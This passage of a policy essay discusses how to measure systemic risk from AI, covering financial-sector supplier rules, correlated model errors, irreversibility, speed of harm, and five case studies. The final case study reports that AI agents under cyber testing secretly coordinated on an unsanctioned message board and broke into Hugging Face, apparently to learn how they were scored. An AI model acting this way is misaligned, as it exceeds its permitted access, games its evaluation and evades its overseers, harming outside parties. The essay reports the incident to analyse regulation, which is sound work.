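- In at least one category, 10 per cent of firms have no alternative supplier with enough capacity, or would find it "highly difficult" to switch.

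The authorities then examine how badly an interruption would affect the customers, how critical the service is to them, and whether the systemically important customers depend on one another. They also consider whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors for several services.

Model B's developer would probably fail at the first stage. Suppose its three payment companies hold 40 per cent of the assets in their category but make up only 1 per cent of the firms (three of 300). The developer would then miss the first condition despite the companies' size. The 40 hospitals don't count, because DORA covers only finance.

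A cross-sector version could use the same structure but measure size differently in each sector, for example by intensive-care beds for hospitals and households served for water companies. A high share of either customers or capacity should probably be enough, since a few large organisations can be as important as many small ones.

The condition about alternatives is the most useful part for AI, because it covers whether they have enough capacity. Each of the 40 hospitals might name the same second supplier as its backup. If that supplier could take on only ten of them at short notice, 30 would have no replacement when Model B failed, and asking each hospital separately would not reveal the shortfall.

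The European Supervisory Authorities used financial firms' registers of their technology contracts to draw up a list of critical suppliers, published on 18 November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The 19 companies on it include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*).

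Designation under DORA applies to a company or corporate group rather than a single product, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting one model into several versions. The authorities must also assess subcontractors, so a developer that supplies banks only through a cloud company could still come under review.

### What financial firms report about AI

Finance also has some of the best data on dependence, although much of it is from 2024. The FSB draws on surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that outside companies had implemented 33 per cent of the AI uses in British financial services in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. When firms named their model suppliers, the top three accounted for 44 per cent of mentions, up from 18 per cent. Counting mentions doesn't show how much firms use each supplier's models.

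Firms rated only about 16 per cent of these outsourced uses as highly material to their business, which implies that about 5 per cent of all AI uses were both outsourced and highly material. This suggests that dependence was growing quickly but that few important operations relied on outside AI in 2024. However, the firms made these ratings themselves, and a firm may not know how much it needs a tool until the tool stops working.

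The FSB proposes indicators for monitoring this dependence. They would also be useful outside finance, as the hospital examples in this table suggest.

| What to measure | FSB indicator for finance | Possible version for hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Use of suppliers | Share of AI applications that other companies implement | Share of clinical software that runs on an outside model |
| Criticality | Number of critical AI applications from other companies | Number of treatments that stop without the model |
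| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier or closely connected suppliers | Number of emergency departments that use the same model |
| Substitutability | Cost and time of switching | Hours needed to return to manual dosing |
| Systemic importance | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations rely on outside AI | Number of hospitals that use the model and have no other hospital within an hour's drive |

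These indicators can still overstate how many alternatives a customer has. The FSB divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: computer chips, cloud services, training data, models and applications. Two models from different developers may run on the same cloud, so a hospital that keeps one as a backup for the other could lose both in one outage. The three leading cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use in the British survey. A model that the hospital runs on its own computers would be a safer backup. But the FSB warns that having too many suppliers makes a firm's systems complex and hard to manage.

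Outages can reveal dependence that surveys miss. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. If trading changes when a chatbot is down, some investors must have been using it. The method works less well for slow errors, because a model can give bad advice all week without an outage.

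Regulators know even less about whether AI makes financial firms act alike. The FSB reports that no direct indicators exist yet and that there is little evidence so far of an effect on markets. It suggests counting how many firms use each popular model, but this would miss cases where different models behave alike.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If hospitals use five models from five companies, concentration looks low. Whether this protects patients depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

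Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, using 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another, Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Leaving out the other questions stops accurate models from looking alike merely because both are often right.

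On Helm, each question has three wrong answers, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. Models' average agreement when both were wrong was 60 per cent. On the other leaderboard it was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

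These figures can correct a simple measure of concentration. Suppose that each of five models serves a fifth of the clinics. Two clinics picked at random then have a 20 per cent chance of using the same model. If different models give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong, the average rate across all pairs of clinics is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68 per cent. With random errors it would be about 47 per cent, and with a single model 100 per cent. Moving from one model to five would therefore help, but much less than one would expect from the number of models. Real dosing errors could give a different result, because a doctor's question has more than three possible wrong answers.

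Kim and colleagues also examined why models make the same errors. Sharing a developer or a basic design was associated with more agreement, which fits the idea, studied earlier by Bommasani and colleagues, that shared components produce similar outputs. Higher accuracy was also associated with more agreement. In their statistical model of the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree about 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong. This rises to about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points.

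This is a problem for a policy that relies on competition to provide variety, because hospitals will tend to buy the most accurate models. But part of the pattern may come from the test. Better models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors fall on hard questions, some of which have one especially tempting wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that both answer correctly will also appear to share an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and that some questions are harder than others.

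### Rejected everywhere

When hiring models share errors, the same applicant can be rejected by every employer. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the employers used the same model, 75 per cent would get none.

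Not all of this exclusion is unfair, because some applicants are unsuited to the job. Employers also have little reason to choose at random. The simulation shows how far from independent applicants' chances can be even when employers use different models, but not how many of the 20 per cent deserved an interview.

In a second simulation, each employer could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. Earlier theoretical work, including a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, had predicted that employers would make worse hires if they all used the same algorithm. As predicted, among the simulated markets that used AI, the one with a single shared model was the worst at hiring the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. But the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get ones they preferred, because the same people received several offers and could choose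 among them.

Employers did best when they used the latest models, even though these models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. A regulator that forced hospitals to use different models could therefore do harm if some had to use a less accurate one. A better approach would be to ask for variety where this reduces accuracy only slightly, especially in the tools that check the main model's work.

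A second model may be a weak check on the first. Kim and colleagues had one model grade another's answers. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In some cases the overestimate was especially large for models from the same company. A hospital that uses one model to check another's doses should therefore first test whether the two make the same dosing errors.

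### Four levels of risk

Hacker and colleagues place systemic risk from AI at four levels:

- *One model.* Many organisations adopt the same model, so its errors reach hiring, lending and content moderation together.
- *Several models.* Different models fail in similar or connected ways, for example because their developers used similar training data.
- *Model and platform.* A large platform spreads a model's output, as X did with the intimate images that Grok produced.
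- *Model and institution.* Police, courts, governments or banks build a model into their decisions. A system that predicts crime from biased records, for instance, can send more officers to the same neighbourhoods.

A test of one model can't detect risk at the second level. Suppose that a law covers any model used by at least 25 per cent of hospitals, and that three models are each used by a different 20 per cent. The law covers none of them. If all three give the same wrong dose of a new drug, 60 per cent of hospitals make the same error together. Separate tests could find the wrong dose in each model, but each result would look like an ordinary fault in a model outside the law.

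Lowering the threshold to 20 per cent would bring in all three models, but someone would still have to compare their answers to the same questions to find out whether they fail together. Twenty models make 190 pairs, which is manageable, and Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already collect the necessary data. The AI Office is better placed to do this than any provider, because a provider can't require its rivals to take a test or correct their models. If the office found that two models shared many dosing errors, it could at least warn hospitals not to rely on one to check the other.

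Finance is a useful precedent. Hacker and colleagues argue that defining systemic risk by the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research on systemic risk, which focuses on interaction. This criticism applies fairly to the AI Act's classification test, because a regulator applies training compute and benchmark thresholds to one model at a time. But the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to the capabilities of "models" in the plural, which leaves the AI Office some room to consider several together.

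At the other two levels, the regulator needs information about the model's surroundings. Testing Grok alone can show that it produces intimate images on request, but not how many people will see them on X. Hacker and colleagues report that recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a model built into a very large platform meets the Act's duties if the platform complies with the Digital Services Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. They accept this presumption only if the platform assesses the model and its own distribution system together. For a search engine such as Bing, that would mean testing both how often the model gives false answers and how search results affect which of those answers people see.

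### Who knows which model a hospital uses?

Developers often can't measure how much each sector depends on their models. A developer knows which companies pay for its API, but it may not know which clinics buy dosing software from one of those companies, and it may have no record of who runs its open-weight models. It may therefore be unable to distinguish a model's use in a hospital's dosing tool from its use in a recipe app.

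The clinics may not know either, because each has a contract with the software company, which may have one with a cloud company, which may have one with the developer. The FSB considers these indirect suppliers one of the hardest areas to assess. Even direct use can be hard to classify, because when firms modify a model they bought, some report it as an outside product and others as their own.

Under DORA, financial firms record their own contracts in registers, so the information comes from the customer. A similar register for hospitals, power companies and other essential services could record five facts: what the AI does, which model and version it uses, who supplies it, how long the service can run without it, and what the backup is. Software companies would also have to tell these customers which model their products use. Otherwise, the thousand clinics would all enter the name of the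 same dosing software, another thousand might enter a different product built on the same model, and the register would not show that they all depend on that model.

The cost depends mostly on how many organisations have to report. As an invented example, if 20,000 organisations each spent 30 hours a year on the register, at €50 an hour for staff time, the total would be €30 million a year. Limiting the register to the 2,000 most important would cut this to €3 million, before the cost of running it. A regulator might therefore start with services that people can't do without. This would miss a small software company that serves thousands of minor clinics, so the regulator would need to add some suppliers by judgement.

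The FSB suggests keeping costs down by adding a few valuable questions to reports that firms already file. One authority achieved a very high response rate to a voluntary survey and credited its simple questions. But infrequent reports quickly become outdated. Fewer than half of the financial authorities that answered the FSB's survey collect data on AI every year, and none collect it more often. A software company can replace the model behind its product in a day, so the register should require notice of each change for critical services.

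Attackers could also use a full register to find the model whose failure would close the most hospitals. The regulator would have to restrict access to individual entries and publish only aggregate figures, such as the share of emergency departments that depend on the three most common models.

Finally, a hospital may be wrong about its backup. It might report that pharmacists can calculate doses by hand within an hour, although most of them have left or haven't done it for years. To test this, the hospital could run a drill in which it disconnects the model from non-urgent work for an afternoon and records how many doses the staff calculate, how many are wrong and how long patients wait.

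## How can irreversibility and speed be tested?

A hospital that fails a drill of this kind has a small problem if it can rehire pharmacists within a month. If its former pharmacists have retired and nobody has trained new ones, it may depend on the model for years. Two models with the same number of critical customers can therefore pose very different risks. The Code of Practice lists both difficulty of reversal and high velocity among its contributing characteristics.

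### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People use "irreversible" to describe three things, each of which needs its own measure: a harm that nobody can undo, a situation that is slow or expensive to leave, and an act that nobody can take back.

| What is irreversible | Example | Closest measure | Available before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a person | Death from a wrong dose | Deaths and permanent injuries | Only as a forecast |
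| The state of an institution | Clinics that no longer have pharmacists | Time and cost of restoring the service; share of tasks with a working fallback | Only where the model replaces one already in use |
| An act | Publishing a model's parameters | Copies outside the developer's control | The developer knows whether it will publish, but not how many copies people will make |

Asking whether harm is permanent helps distinguish between injuries, such as those of a patient who recovers in a week and one who loses a kidney. It adds nothing to a count of deaths, since every death is permanent.

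An institution's recovery time depends on how many others need to recover at once. Suppose 1,000 clinics each had a pharmacist, and 800 of the pharmacists left after the clinics adopted a model. One clinic could hire a replacement from another in a few weeks. But if only 300 pharmacists would return and the country can train 100 extra a year, filling all 800 posts would take five years. A large gap between the recovery time for one clinic and the time for all of them is a good sign of systemic risk, because it shows that the total supply of pharmacists has shrunk. The cost of restoration can hide this shortage, because higher salaries can't fill the remaining posts until more pharmacists are trained.

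The share of tasks with a working fallback is quicker to measure. If a hospital uses the model for 20 tasks and drills show that staff can do 12 of them without it, the share is 60 per cent. The hospital should still list the other eight, because the share counts all tasks equally and one of the eight may be critical, such as dosing in intensive care.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a practical definition of an irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. It covers incidents with high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates separately from general-purpose models. Its signs of irreversibility include damage that requires rebuilding, patient records that nobody can reliably restore, and the loss of a power substation that would take years to replace. In the guidance, then, "irreversible" often means "very slow to reverse". The list doesn't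 mention trained staff, who can take as long to replace as a substation. The two-day reporting deadline is often too short to tell whether a disruption is irreversible, so the Commission wants an initial report in unclear cases.

### Publishing a model's weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault for every user or withdraw the model. It loses this power once it publishes the model's parameters, also called *weights*, or someone steals them. Anyone who obtains the weights can keep the old version, copy it and try to remove its safeguards.

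Download figures undercount the copies of a published model because they leave out those that people pass on to one another. The danger also depends on who has the copies. Suppose that 10,000 organisations run a model that sometimes gives wrong doses, and 95 per cent install a corrected version within a month. Only 500 faulty copies remain, so most of the danger of accidents has gone. If the model instead helps people make chemical weapons, the correction achieves much less, because a terrorist will keep the old version and needs only one copy. A regulator concerned with accidents should therefore count the uncorrected copies still in use. For deliberate misuse, it matters more whether anyone outside the developer's control has the weights at all.

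A developer that plans to publish a model can determine before release whether it could later recall it. This doesn't show whether the model is dangerous, since a harmless translation model can't be recalled after publication either. Publication can make dependence easier to reverse, because a hospital with its own copy can keep using the model if the developer goes bankrupt.

### How environmental law grades recovery

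Environmental regulators already have to decide how much a slow recovery matters. The EU's Environmental Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2004/35/CE* (2004), compares a damaged habitat with its baseline condition, which is roughly its state before the damage. The directive's *Annex I Criteria Referred to in Article 2(1)(a)* call for measurable data, such as the number of animals, the area affected and the capacity for natural regeneration. They include three rules that could be useful for AI:

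- Changes smaller than normal natural fluctuations don't have to count as significant.
- Neither does damage that will disappear "within a short time and without intervention".
- Damage with a proven effect on human health always counts.

If clinics normally cancel between 80 and 120 appointments a day, an outage that raises the number from 100 to 110 would not be significant under the first rule. A larger outage might still not count under the second rule if the clinics caught up within days. But an outage that injured a patient would count however quickly the clinics recovered.

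The comparison has limits. New pharmacists have to be trained, whereas a meadow may regrow unaided. Ecologists can often survey similar land nearby, but once nearly every clinic uses AI, few without it will be left to compare against. A regulator would therefore have to measure how well clinics work without AI before most of them adopt it. It would also have to define "a short time" in numbers, which the directive doesn't do.

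Annex II of the directive covers *interim losses*, the benefits lost while nature recovers. The longer recovery takes, the more compensatory restoration the directive requires. A regulator could apply this idea to clinics by multiplying the share of the service lost by the number of days. By this measure, a clinic loses the equivalent of two full days of consultations if an outage stops half of them for four days, and five full days if a staff shortage stops 5 per cent of them for 100 days.

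This method would make a permanent loss infinite unless later years counted for less. If each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before, a permanent loss counts about 33 times as much as the same loss lasting one year. At 5 per cent, it counts 20 times as much. The rate is a political choice, but both of these rates give irreversibility a large but finite weight.

### Speed of harm and speed of response

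The same amount of harm can be easy or impossible to contain, depending on how fast it happens. In this invented example, a faulty update will cause 10,000 extra wrong doses at the thousand clinics before the next scheduled update removes the fault, unless someone stops it sooner. Investigators need one day to notice a clear rise in errors, and the developer needs four more days to withdraw the update.

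A response that takes five days prevents none of the harm if 10,000 extra wrong doses occur at a rate of 5,000 a day, because all of them have happened after two days. At 100 a day, the harm would take 100 days to reach the same total, so the response limits it to 500 wrong doses and prevents 95 per cent of the harm.

A regulator could divide the response time by the time the harm takes to run its course. This ratio is 2.5 for the fast fault and 0.05 for the slower one. If the ratio is above 1, the harm is over before anyone can stop it, so only precautions taken in advance will help. For example, the developer could send each update to ten clinics first. The fast fault would then cause about 50 extra wrong doses a day instead of 5,000. Developers can time a practice withdrawal before release, but they have to estimate how fast a fault would spread.

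Legal reporting deadlines are too slow for fast faults. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission's draft gives organisations that use a high-risk system 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. The provider then has up to ten days to report a death, and authorities have seven days to act on the report. After a death, 18 days could therefore pass without anyone missing a deadline. Medical devices mostly follow separate reporting rules. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that providers must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident. These reports help regulators learn from incidents and respond to slow ones, but in a fast fault the developer must be able to act without waiting for an authority.

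Very slow harm is difficult for the opposite reason, because people may not notice it. Suppose the clinics already give about 100 wrong doses a day for unrelated reasons. If these errors are independent, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 10. Investigators who wait until the accumulated extra errors exceed three standard deviations of the usual total need about 9*b*/*e*² days, where *b* is the usual number of errors a day and *e* is the number of extra ones. With five extra errors a day, this takes 36 days if the clinics combine their records. A single clinic that usually gives one wrong dose every ten days would need 36,000 days, or about 99 years, to detect the same 5% increase.

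| Extra wrong doses a day | Time to reach 10,000 | Total if clinics combine records | Total if each clinic looks only at its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 days | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 days | 500 | 9,400 |
| 5 | 2,000 days | 200 | 10,000 |

The totals include the four days needed to withdraw the update. The slowest fault does the least harm when records are combined, but otherwise it does as much harm as the fastest.

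### Harm that builds up

Some slow harm comes from causes that a developer can't withdraw. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. A *decisive* risk involves a sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligent system taking control of the world's resources. An *accumulative* risk involves many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse.

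Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a thought experiment set in 2040. Years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and job losses have left societies divided and less able to cooperate. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, and market crashes, riots and wars follow. She doesn't estimate the scenario's probability.

She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This is good evidence that disruption can travel far, but weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since help can travel through the same connections.

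Current legal tests can miss accumulative harm even when it doesn't threaten humanity. If the thousand clinics dismiss their pharmacists over ten years, no single dismissal comes near the American thresholds for an incident or counts as a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act. If the model then goes offline for a day, clinics that could once have managed without it have to close. An incident report would cover the outage, but the harm depended mostly on the dismissals over the previous ten years.

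### Trends and their causes

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. She leaves the values of the critical thresholds to later work. A regulator could hold surprise drills at the clinics each year and record the share of clinics that can calculate doses by hand within an hour.

Suppose that 90 per cent can do so now, that the share falls by six percentage points a year, and that below 60 per cent the remaining clinics couldn't cope with everyone's patients. The share would reach 60 per cent in five years. If training enough pharmacists also takes five years, the regulator has to start now, while the share still looks healthy, rather than wait for it to fall to 60 per cent. The regulator would also need a reasonably large sample, because a fall from 90 to 84 per cent could easily be chance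 with drills at 100 clinics but probably not at 400.

In response to the objection that such effects are too complex to track or predict, Kasirzadeh argues that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, though she accepts that this will take significant development. Her argument justifies collecting the data, but it doesn't show that the warnings will be reliable, and she treats the choice of early warning signals as an open question. Her account also suggests that a straight-line forecast may be too optimistic, because each disruption makes the next one harder to absorb.

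Tracing a trend to one model is harder still. Pharmacists may leave because of low pay, retirement or budget cuts, and the clinics may use models from five companies. Researchers could compare clinics that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't. If the first group lost 30 per cent of its pharmacists and the second lost 20 per cent, AI might explain the ten-point difference. A model that made up 40 per cent of AI use would then account for four of those points, but only if every model had the same effect. Even the ten-point estimate may be wrong, because clinics without AI could have hired pharmacists whom the others dismissed.

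This is a strong objection to using trends to decide which models to regulate, but a weaker one to acting on those trends in other ways. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate. Governments can limit emissions without tracing a particular flood to a particular factory. Similarly, a health ministry could require every clinic to keep someone who can calculate doses, without deciding which model caused the decline.

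### A threshold or a weight?

OpenAI uses irreversibility as part of its threshold for deciding which risks to track most closely. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires these risks to meet five criteria, one of which is that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow harm therefore meets this criterion only if no feasible measure could remedy it. When OpenAI added AI self-improvement to these risks, it described the danger as potentially irremediable. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the April 2025 framework the foundation of its approach.

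*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a LessWrong post, agrees that it makes sense to exclude harms that people can deal with once they begin. But it describes this criterion as the only technical reason its writer could find for excluding persuasion. Persuasion might be impossible to undo, because the people affected would no longer want to undo it.

The loss of pharmacists raises a similar problem. The clinics could easily reverse the first 100 dismissals, but reversing 800 would take five years. A company that tested for irreversibility at release would find none, and by the time the harm met the criterion, the best chance to prevent it would have passed. Strictly requiring irreversibility would also exclude severe harm that ends quickly, such as a three-day blackout. But if irreversibility were enough by itself, even one death would count as systemic.

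For most harms, irreversibility therefore works better as a weight than as a requirement. The Commission's draft guidance uses it as both. A disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible to count, while for damage to property or the environment, permanence is one factor among several. Weighting suits AI better because a regulator can give more weight to the number of dependent hospitals as their recovery time grows from a day to a year. The weights would be open to dispute, and companies would argue for low ones, but publishing a scale would at least stop a regulator from choosing them after an incident.

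Publishing a model's weights is the main exception, because it happens at a definite moment and the developer cannot undo it. If a model meets a test for dangerous capabilities, the decision to publish its weights should trigger extra duties. One could be to test the model with its safeguards removed, since some people who download it will remove them.

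## Do the tests agree when applied to actual cases?

ESM3, a family of AI models for designing proteins, includes one whose weights anyone can download and which falls far below the EU AI Act's compute threshold. Some researchers want the European Commission to designate it as posing systemic risk. The tests are hard to apply to four other cases, for different reasons: a model with strong hacking skills but few users, an older model with many users, the sexualised images that people made with Grok on X, and a break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

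### ESM3, a specialist in proteins

Users give ESM3 whatever they know about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function, and the model predicts the rest. Biohub's *ESM3* suggests uses in medicine, research and clean energy. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and is available only through an API with safety filters. Anyone can download a version with 1.4 billion parameters.

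Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the developer should have to assess and reduce the risk of someone using ESM3 to make a biological weapon. They divide an attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements across the steps multiply, as they do in a cyberattack, but one very difficult step can still keep the overall chance of success tiny. Suppose six steps each have a 50 per cent chance of success and the seventh, which ESM3 doesn't help with, has a one in 1,000 chance. If ESM3 raises the chance for four of the six to 60 per cent, the overall chance increases from one in 64,000 to about one in 31,000.

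The researchers acknowledge that their ratings of the steps are subjective and unsupported by measurements. They also combine obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection into one step, although these may be the hardest parts. They cite Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

ESM3 may also be legally excluded, because only a general-purpose model can be a model with systemic risk, and the AI Act doesn't settle whether doing many tasks within biology is general enough. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 support excluding it. Their indicative test requires more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video,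 whereas ESM3 produces proteins.

Qureshi and colleagues reply that the guidelines aren't binding, and that Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of model inputs and outputs. The annex example is their best legal argument because it suggests that lawmakers had biology in mind, but it could equally refer to a chatbot that also handles biological sequences. They want the Commission to read "generality" broadly, designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines. A slower remedy would be to amend the Act to let the Commission designate models that aren't general-purpose.

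Qureshi and colleagues weaken their case by combining the compute of the largest ESM3 with the availability of the smallest. They attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the smallest version, which would be ten times the guidelines' figure. But *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, 2025) gives that number for the largest version, and about 2.7 × 10²¹ for a small version with as many training steps as the open one. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, confirms both figures. It gives about 1.06 × 10²⁴ for the largest version (98.5 billion parameters, 1.8 trillion tokens) and about 2.7 × 10²¹ for the small one (1.4 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens). The downloadable model's compute is therefore about 1/37 of the guidelines' figure and 1/3,700 of the 10²⁵ threshold.

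A lower threshold for biology would not have solved this. President Biden's revoked order set one at 10²³ operations, and Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that developers of models above it had to report on their cybersecurity and safety testing. The largest ESM3 model would have exceeded that threshold, but the version anyone can download would not.

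The developer, EvolutionaryScale, also tried to make the open version safer. Its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says the company removed virus data from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents. Hayes reports that this lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations on viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, the level of a crude method that uses no information about the protein family. For other proteins, the correlation barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that testers could recover hazardous proteins from ESM3 despite the filtering.

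It is therefore unclear how much danger the open version adds. If it adds a lot, designation would come too late to restrict access, because people already have copies.

### Claude Mythos Preview, a strong model with few users

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later added about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Even if all of these roughly 200 organisations were in the EU, they would amount to about 2 per cent of the Annex XIII threshold of 10,000 business users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic didn't plan to make the preview generally available.

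A capability test easily flags this model because it succeeded in most of its attempts at a simulated attack on a company's network, but a reach test does not flag it.

A test of dependence probably misses it too. The partners use the model to look for flaws in software, so an outage would leave them without a tool but wouldn't stop their banks or cloud services. The danger is that an attacker could use such a model to find a flaw in a program that thousands of hospitals run. The hospitals could then all fail together even if none of them had ever used AI, so a register of the AI models that hospitals depend on wouldn't show this risk.

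Limited access also keeps the release reversible. US export controls made Anthropic's successor model, Mythos 5, unavailable for a time, and Anthropic later restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval.

But limiting a model to a small number of users, which can reduce misuse, also makes it harder for outsiders to gather independent evidence about the risk. In May 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic had to give the Commission assurances and reduce the potential risks, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). He said that the question wasn't about access. Yet the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until September to test Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic first signalled that the EU would get access, and it didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1, according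 to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

### An older model with many users

Older and simpler models also cause serious harm. Hacker and colleagues cite fake nude pictures made with image models well behind the frontier, and outdated AI that keeps failing in banks. But it is hard to name a real model that fits this case, because companies publish user figures for whole services, such as ChatGPT search, rather than for individual models.

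The case therefore has to be partly invented. Suppose an older model took 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and is about as capable as Qwen2.5-72B, which newer models have long overtaken. Suppose also that 20 million people in the EU use it each month and that the thousand clinics buy dosing software built on it. Tests of reach and dependence would flag this model, but tests of compute and capability would not. If the clinics' software used Llama 3.1 405B instead, the compute test would flag the model, although patients would face much the same danger.

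The AI Act's risk test could miss this case too, since a frontier model might give just as many wrong doses.

### Grok's images on X

Many people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, and the images reached an audience through X. Hacker and colleagues call this a nearly perfect example of a risk that comes from combining a model with a platform. Testing Grok alone would show that it produces such images, but far less advanced models produce them too. The risk therefore does not easily meet the AI Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

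The Digital Services Act handles the case better. X is above the Act's user threshold, so the platform must examine risks such as gender-based violence, no matter how advanced the image generator is.

Even so, X's user count shows only the possible audience. It would be the same whether people made images of ten women or 100,000. To judge the harm, a regulator would need to know how many people appeared in the images, how many viewers saw them and how quickly X removed them. It could also ask whether women stopped posting photographs or left the platform, a collective harm that a count of images would leave out.

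The case doesn't meet the American thresholds, because the images killed nobody and damaged no property. It doesn't meet a test of dependence either, since no essential service stops when Grok does. A test of irreversibility gives a mixed result, because the company can stop Grok from making new images within hours but can't delete the copies people have saved.

Hacker and colleagues propose a "reciprocal risk analysis" for combined systems like this one. The platform's operator would assess how AI changes the platform's existing risks, the model's provider would assess how the platform changes the model's risks, and both would look for risks that arise only when the two are combined.

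### A break-in during a test

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capabilities broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation scored them.

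The harm happened during testing and didn't depend on customers using the model, so counting users or dependent businesses would not have detected it. A capability test could have warned of the danger, but this break-in began during such a test. A rule that requires providers to test dangerous models must therefore also require them to contain the tests. According to Business Standard, Anthropic, too, said in July that its models had hacked three organisations.

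The American laws cover autonomous cyberattacks, but this one is unlikely to have reached their thresholds for casualties or property damage. It could still be reportable under the deception part of their incident test, although lawyers could dispute whether using a hidden message board counts as deception. That dispute wouldn't matter under the FRONTIER Act if OpenAI had lost control of the model, because the Act doesn't require an injury.

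The number of agents suggests a kind of correlated failure that none of the six tests measures. Like the thousand clinics, the agents didn't act independently. About 700 joined because they shared information and probably also because they shared a model. Hacker and colleagues include coordinated failures among many autonomous agents in their account of systemic risk. A company that tests agents one at a time could miss such failures.

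### The results side by side

The table applies six tests to each case. The criteria are 10²⁵ FLOP for compute, a match with the most advanced models for capability, the American state figures for harm, and the EU's user thresholds for reach. A case meets the dependence test if essential services would stop without the model, and the irreversibility test if the developer can't undo the release or the harm. "Yes" means the test flags the case, and "unclear" means there isn't enough public information to tell.

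| Test | ESM3 | Mythos Preview | Older model (partly invented) | Grok on X | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | No | Probably | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Capability | Only in proteins | Yes | No | Not for these images | Yes |
| Harm | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Probably not |
| Reach | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes, through X | No |
| Dependence | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
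| Irreversibility | Yes, for the open version | No, unless stolen | Unclear | Yes, for saved copies | Unclear |

The harm entries for ESM3 and Mythos Preview are unclear because they depend on forecasts. The older model gets a "no" because the American laws don't cover wrong doses given by mistake.

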